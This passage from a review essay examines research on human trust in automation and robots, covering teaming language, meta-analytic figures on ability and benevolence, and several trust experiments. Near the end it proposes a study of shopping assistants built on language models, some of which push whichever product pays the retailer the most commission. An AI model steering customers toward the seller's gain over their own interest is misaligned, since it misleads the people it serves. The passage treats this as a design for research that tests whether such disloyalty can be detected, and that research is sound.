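An operator can also sensibly rely on a machine that does a job worse than they would, because this frees them for something more important. Suppose a signaller could save five minutes of delay by routing trains through a junction by hand, but would then be too busy to prevent 20 minutes of delay elsewhere. The signaller should leave the junction to the automation, even if they correctly believe they would do the routing better.

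These examples show that calibration is not enough, but they do not show that responsiveness helps. Navigation is a case where it could help. A navigation service may offer the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoids motorways, but Klein and colleagues note that a traveller may want the least confusing route instead. That route depends on the roads and landmarks the traveller already knows, so two people making the same journey may need different directions. To find it, the service would have to learn something about the traveller.

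Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, in which an assistant adapted its display to the user's trust rating, gives some support for the idea. But tracking someone's goals and knowledge through a day's work is much harder than responding to a single rating, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether machines can do it well.

The National Academies committee objected that researchers usually treat trust as reliance or compliance in a single risky situation, when trust in a team develops over many interactions and also affects whether people cooperate. The committee found too little research on how partners negotiate and align their goals, and noted that most studies assume a shared goal.

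That assumption often fails in military operations, which the committee had particularly in mind. A commander may distrust an AI system that performs well because it uses information from a wider area than the commander can see, and so seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. Its record of correct outputs would not resolve the disagreement. The commander needs to learn what the system has taken into account, and may need to redirect it if it has overlooked something. The committee therefore recommended research on directability alongside work on transparency and explanation.

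It also recommended measuring trust through cooperation. Following Chiou and Lee, it distinguished coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, in which partners give up some individual benefit for a greater benefit to the team. Between people, someone who gives something up to help a colleague has passed a "strain test", and such acts are known to strengthen trust. This test is harder to apply to machines. If a scheduling system lends one unit's truck to another, the first unit's soldiers lose the use of it, but the system doesn't obviously give up anything.

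Most of these conclusions are expert opinion, and the committee often labels them as its own judgment. They set out what researchers should study, but are weaker evidence about what works. The committee also acknowledges that transparency and explanations may not always be necessary, since people work successfully with animals that do not share their mental models. How much shared understanding a partnership needs probably depends on how often its goals and circumstances change.

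### Should people call machines teammates?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe machines as partners. Groom and Nass objected in 2007 that robots lack much of what people need in a teammate, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should treat computers as powerful tools under human control. On this view, calling a machine a teammate encourages people to trust it too much. A user who thinks of an agent as a colleague may expect it to mention a missing file without being told to, but OpenAI's tests suggest that users can't yet safely rely on this.

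In a related objection that Klein and colleagues discuss, William Clancey argues that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, not just a task, so he prefers to call software agents assistants. Klein and colleagues largely accept the difference but keep the word "teamwork" because they think it helps designers avoid unpleasant surprises. For example, a designer who asks what a good colleague would say when altitude limits have been deleted can quickly discover that the pilot needs to be told.

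The critics have reason to worry. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja call software that recommends decisions a "machine teammate", although they also describe computers as emotionally detached and without benevolence or integrity. They advise designers to build trust by making algorithms seem more human. If a system lacks benevolence and integrity, a human manner could still lead people to expect them. Dreslin and Baweja base their advice on the finding that people often trust machines less than human partners even when the machines are more accurate. Raising trust would therefore sometimes bring it closer to what a system's accuracy warrants, but a human manner would also raise trust in inaccurate systems.

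Experiments could test whether the word "teammate" itself causes overtrust. Researchers could give two groups the same agent, call it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and see which group checks the agent's work less.

Designers can provide for interdependence without settling that question or calling the machine a teammate. Drivers in traffic coordinate by signalling, behaving as others expect and turning on their hazard lights when they can't. Yet, as Klein and colleagues point out, they have never met and are in no sense a team. MITRE's *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance* uses the language of teams but treats common ground as something for designers to support, partly through proactive communication. An engineer could write the same requirement for a tool by specifying that it must list every input it could not find and ask before changing the task. Testers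 can check whether it does both.

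## Do motives and social qualities explain anything that performance does not?

Critics of narrow trust argue that people need goodwill and principles from a partner. If so, belief in those qualities should affect trust even when performance stays the same. Researchers can test this by giving people machines that perform equally well but seem to have different motives. If trust differs between the machines, that would show that such beliefs matter to people, though not that the beliefs are true.

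### What people look for in one another

Studies of trust at work provide the usual benchmark. Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled 132 samples of adults in work settings in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007). After a correction for unreliable measurement, trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.62 with integrity. Each still predicted trust in a statistical model that included all three and people's general tendency to trust, with weights of 0.39 for ability, 0.26 for benevolence and 0.15 for integrity. Someone may therefore trust one of two equally able colleagues more because that colleague seems kinder or more principled.

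But the three overlap heavily, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.68. The published correlations allow a rough calculation of how much each adds.

| What we know about the other person | Share of the differences in trust it explains |
|---|---|
| Perceived ability only | 45% |
| Perceived benevolence and integrity only | 47% |
| All three | 54% |

Benevolence and integrity explain about 9 percentage points beyond what ability explains, and ability explains about 7 beyond what those two explain. The other 38 points could be due to ability or to the other two qualities. Capable people may also tend to be considerate, or employees who like a manager may rate that manager highly on everything. In many of the studies, the same person rated both the colleague's qualities and their own trust, which can inflate the correlations. Many also collected all their data at one time, so people may have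 thought well of colleagues because they already trusted them.

Integrity correlated at 0.67 with trust in leaders but at 0.13 with trust in coworkers, although the second figure comes from four samples with very different results. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises matter more when one party has power over the other. If the same is true of machines, integrity should matter more to someone applying for a loan than to an operator who can override the system.

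Specialists in automation generally expect performance to matter most. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) propose a scale for judging when autonomous space systems are ready for use. They expect performance to be a major factor in trust because people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then react strongly when it makes mistakes. But they consider it equally important that operators understand how a system works and what its designers intended.

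### A robot that states its intentions

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues varied a robot's stated intentions separately from its reliability. They showed 320 people a video of the robot guarding an entrance. It checked three visitors' credentials, let in those it could verify and told the others to return to a security checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal weapon on one visitor, who was working with the researchers. The experiment combined two levels of reliability with four versions of the robot's stated social intent, so about 40 people saw each combination.

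Reliability affected both how trustworthy people thought the robot was and how much they trusted it. Stated intent affected how trustworthy they thought it was. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, perceived trustworthiness is a belief, and a change in it may or may not make people more willing to be vulnerable to the robot.

In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), Lyons, Jessup and Vo describe a second experiment, which did find an effect on trust. The 340 people they recruited online trusted a security robot more when it was described as having benevolent intentions than when it was described as having self-protective ones. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act on it. Roff and Danks would predict this, since they argue that motives matter when nobody can say in advance what a machine will do.

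However, people can also use a robot's stated intent to predict its performance. A robot that puts its own protection first might use its weapon on a visitor who stumbles into it, and one that puts people first probably would not. Participants may have trusted the benevolent robot more only because they expected it to make fewer bad decisions. The researchers showed everyone the same behavior but did not control for what people expected the robot to do next. Participants also only watched the robot, so these results concern attitudes and not reliance.

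### A machine that shares the user's priorities

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, measured what people did as well as what they said. In an online game, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets or to give up points to take control. Each drone had one of two skill levels. In rain, for example, the skilled drone succeeded 83% of the time and the unskilled one never did. Each drone also had one of two rules for weighing risk, which the researchers called its intention. A bold drone went where there were more targets even if it was likely to fail, and a cautious one preferred safer locations.

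Perceived intention helped to predict who would delegate. Leaving it out of the statistical model worsened the fit about twice as much as leaving out perceived skill. The important factor was whether the drone's attitude to risk matched the participant's own. The table shows the model's predictions for a change in ratings about as large as the difference in ratings between the two kinds of drone.

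| Change in how people rate the drone | Change in the odds that they delegate |
|---|---|
| 23 points more skilled, out of 100 | Up by about 24% |
| 24 points bolder, for people who prefer the bolder option | Up by about 70% |
| 24 points bolder, for people who prefer the safer option | Down by about 35% |

After the searches, participants decided whether to let the drone map terrain and fight fires, without learning how it performed. Firefighting involved the same trade-off between risk and reward as searching, but mapping did not. Ratings of the drone's boldness changed by an average of 16 points between searching and firefighting and 22 points between searching and mapping. Ratings of its skill changed less for mapping, which required about the same ability to fly in bad weather as searching did. These differences are small, but they suggest that people apply what they have learned about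 a machine's priorities to tasks for which it has no record.

However, an attitude to risk isn't goodwill, so it counts as benevolence only under Lee and See's looser definition, in which the other party's motives align with the truster's. A defender of narrow trust can also argue that a cautious person avoids a bold drone only because they expect it to make choices that are wrong by their own standards.

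*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) provides a clearer test of this reply. Students searched a simulated town for gunmen, and at each site a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but if the student met a gunman without it, their character lost some health. The right advice therefore depended on how much the student cared about health and time.

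For example, suppose someone who cares equally about both should send in the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 50%. Someone who cares three times as much about health should then send it whenever the chance is above about 17%. At a site where the chance is 30%, no recommendation is correct for both people.

Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, each with a different adviser. One did not learn the student's priorities. Another learned them and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own priorities. The third learned the student's priorities and adopted them. The table shows the results for 24 students when the advisers started with no information about what people cared about.

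| | Did not learn | Learned but kept its own priorities | Adopted the student's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 100 | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust rose by more than one standard deviation, a large effect, when the adviser adopted the student's priorities. It barely changed when the adviser learned those priorities but did not act on them, so an adviser's knowledge of the user apparently adds little trust unless it improves the advice.

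In another experiment with 30 students, the advisers started with a good estimate of people's priorities, drawn from earlier participants. Average trust was between 71 and 73 for all three advisers, probably because they had little left to adjust. The students said they were less willing to rely on the adviser that adopted their priorities than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that its adjustments made it seem less predictable.

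The differences in team performance were not statistically significant, but this does not show that shared values raised trust independently of performance. The team's score also reflects the students' own decisions. They rejected about 12 of the 40 recommendations from each of the first two advisers, so their own judgment may have made up for poor advice. They also felt that they performed better with the adviser that adopted their priorities.

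In Bhat and Shi's model, trust grows each time a recommendation succeeds, meaning that it worked out at least as well as the alternative by the student's priorities. The model has no separate term for shared values, because sharing the user's values raises trust by making more of the outputs correct. A defender of narrow trust can accept the whole result if "correct" means correct by the operator's goals.

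### The same loss for different reasons

Researchers can test whether people care about motives apart from results by keeping the result the same and changing the reason for it. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues did this in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), using a game played for real money. In each of five rounds, participants lent up to $13 to a partner, who collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn money and could then share the earnings. Some participants had a human partner and others a small humanoid robot. The researchers had recorded the partner's actions in advance.

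In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways:

| Kind of failure | What the partner did |
|---|---|
| Ability | Ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes |
| Benevolence | Collected mostly red boxes, whose earnings only the partner could keep |
| Integrity | Ran well but returned less money than promised, for no apparent reason |

Participants got back the same amount whether their partner was clumsy, selfish or dishonest. If they had cared about motives, the selfish or dishonest partner should have lost more trust than the clumsy one. Clumsiness had the largest effect on ratings of the partner's ability. But selfishness and dishonesty lowered ratings of benevolence and integrity no more than clumsiness did, and participants lent no less to the selfish and dishonest partners than to the clumsy one. The effects were similar for human and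 robot partners, although over time participants lent more to the robot.

At face value, this suggests that people care how much they get back and not why. But only 44 people took part, or about 15 for each kind of failure. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, researchers would detect even a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations only a little more than half the time. The experiment also found no effect of motives among people with human partners, although Colquitt and colleagues' results suggest that motives matter between people. The study was most likely too small to show such an effect, so its null result for robots is only weak evidence that motives don't matter.

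Another approach is to keep the machine's behaviour the same and tell some people that their partner is human. Half the participants in Xie and colleagues' experiment believed another player would choose where the drone went, although the same software made the choices in both groups. They reported trust about 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other half, and thought the partner's decisions were more like their own. But they were not significantly more likely to delegate.

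Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan used the same kind of deception in the pump experiments in *The dynamics of trust* (2000). Operators with a supposedly human partner also considered how trustworthy they themselves seemed, so social expectations can affect reliance without increasing trust in the partner.

Describing a partner as human may also change people's estimate of its skill. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues used an experiment that helps to separate the effect of expected skill from that of being human. They described the support in a simulated X-ray task as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. If people treat the AI like the expert but not like the novice, for example, expected skill probably matters more than whether the partner is human.

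### Qualities that people attribute to machines

Ratings of a machine's benevolence record what people believe about it. *Trusting Robocop* adapted a questionnaire about people by replacing the person with a robot. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I like the robot's values" and one saying that the robot was very concerned about others' welfare. Their answers to the five statements about benevolence were highly consistent, scoring 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This shows they had a coherent impression of the robot, but they could have had one even if the robot had no concern for anyone.

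A questionnaire can also create such an impression by having people rate a quality they would not otherwise have considered. Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust partly avoids this problem. It has separate items for performance, such as reliability, and moral qualities, such as sincerity, and people can answer that a quality does not fit the robot. Researchers can then distinguish people who think a robot is insincere from people who think sincerity does not apply to it. The scale by Jian and colleagues does not make this distinction. But a high sincerity rating still shows only that a person sees the robot as sincere.

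If people trust a machine more because they wrongly believe it has goodwill, their trust may be miscalibrated. Suppose a friendly voice leads people to follow an aid's advice in 90% of cases instead of 70%, and the aid is wrong 20% of the time with either voice. If people accept good and bad advice at the same rate, they will follow 18 errors in every 100 cases instead of 14. They will also follow more good advice, so the voice could still improve their decisions overall if they had trusted the aid too little, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

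In *Trusting social robots*, Sweeney (2022) argues that social robots involve a kind of façade, which makes them easier to trust but could also undermine that trust. Sweeney concludes that, unlike trust in people, trust in these robots must rest on an independent judgment of how reliable the product is. In effect, Sweeney recommends narrow trust for machines that seem to invite a richer kind.

People may still be right to trust a machine more because of its stated purpose. Calling a security robot benevolent might accurately summarise the rules its designers gave it. People who trusted it more would then be better informed, even if the robot felt nothing. The security robot experiments varied what people learned about the robot's intent but did not test whether people could tell a true statement from a false one.

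In the drone experiment, the researchers wrote the rule for each drone's choices, so participants' beliefs about their partner can be checked against the facts. At the end, participants said which of four combinations of skill and boldness their partner had. Those who knew their partner was a robot were right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But among those who thought their partner was human, more than half of the people with an unskilled, cautious partner judged it to be skilled and cautious. Its caution probably hid its lack of skill, because a partner that avoids bad weather fails less often. People can therefore misjudge one quality because of another, even when they see the results.

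### How to separate loyalty from a friendly manner

To separate attributed from actual benevolence, researchers would have to vary what a machine does independently of how it comes across. They could use four shopping assistants built on language models. Two would be loyal, meaning they always recommend the best product for the customer. The other two would recommend whichever suitable product pays the retailer the most commission. One assistant of each kind would have a warm manner and the other a plain one.

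In a first round of purchases, the best product would also pay the highest commission, so all four assistants would give the same advice and build up the same record. Customers would then see a few past sales in which the best product paid a lower commission, which would give them real evidence of whom the assistant serves. Finally, they would decide whether to follow its advice on new purchases where the best product again paid less, without learning how well they had chosen.

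The table shows two possible results, with invented figures for how often customers follow the advice.

| Assistant | If customers respond only to manner | If customers respond only to loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal and warm | 80% | 80% |
| Loyal and plain | 50% | 80% |
| Commission-driven and warm | 80% | 50% |
| Commission-driven and plain | 50% | 50% |

Researchers who compared only the loyal, warm assistant with the commission-driven, plain one would find 80% against 50% in both columns. They might conclude that benevolence increases reliance even if customers were responding only to warmth. With all four assistants, they could tell whether customers trusted the ones that deserved it.

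As in Højmark and colleagues' tests, loyalty here is a disposition and not goodwill in Baier's sense.

The researchers should also ask customers how likely they think the next recommendation is to be the best one for them. If customers who give the same estimate rely equally on loyal and commission-driven assistants, evidence of loyalty matters only because it changes what they expect from the outputs. If they rely more on the loyal assistant even when they expect equally good advice and have the same amount at stake, the assistant's motives matter to them in a way that narrow trust does not capture.
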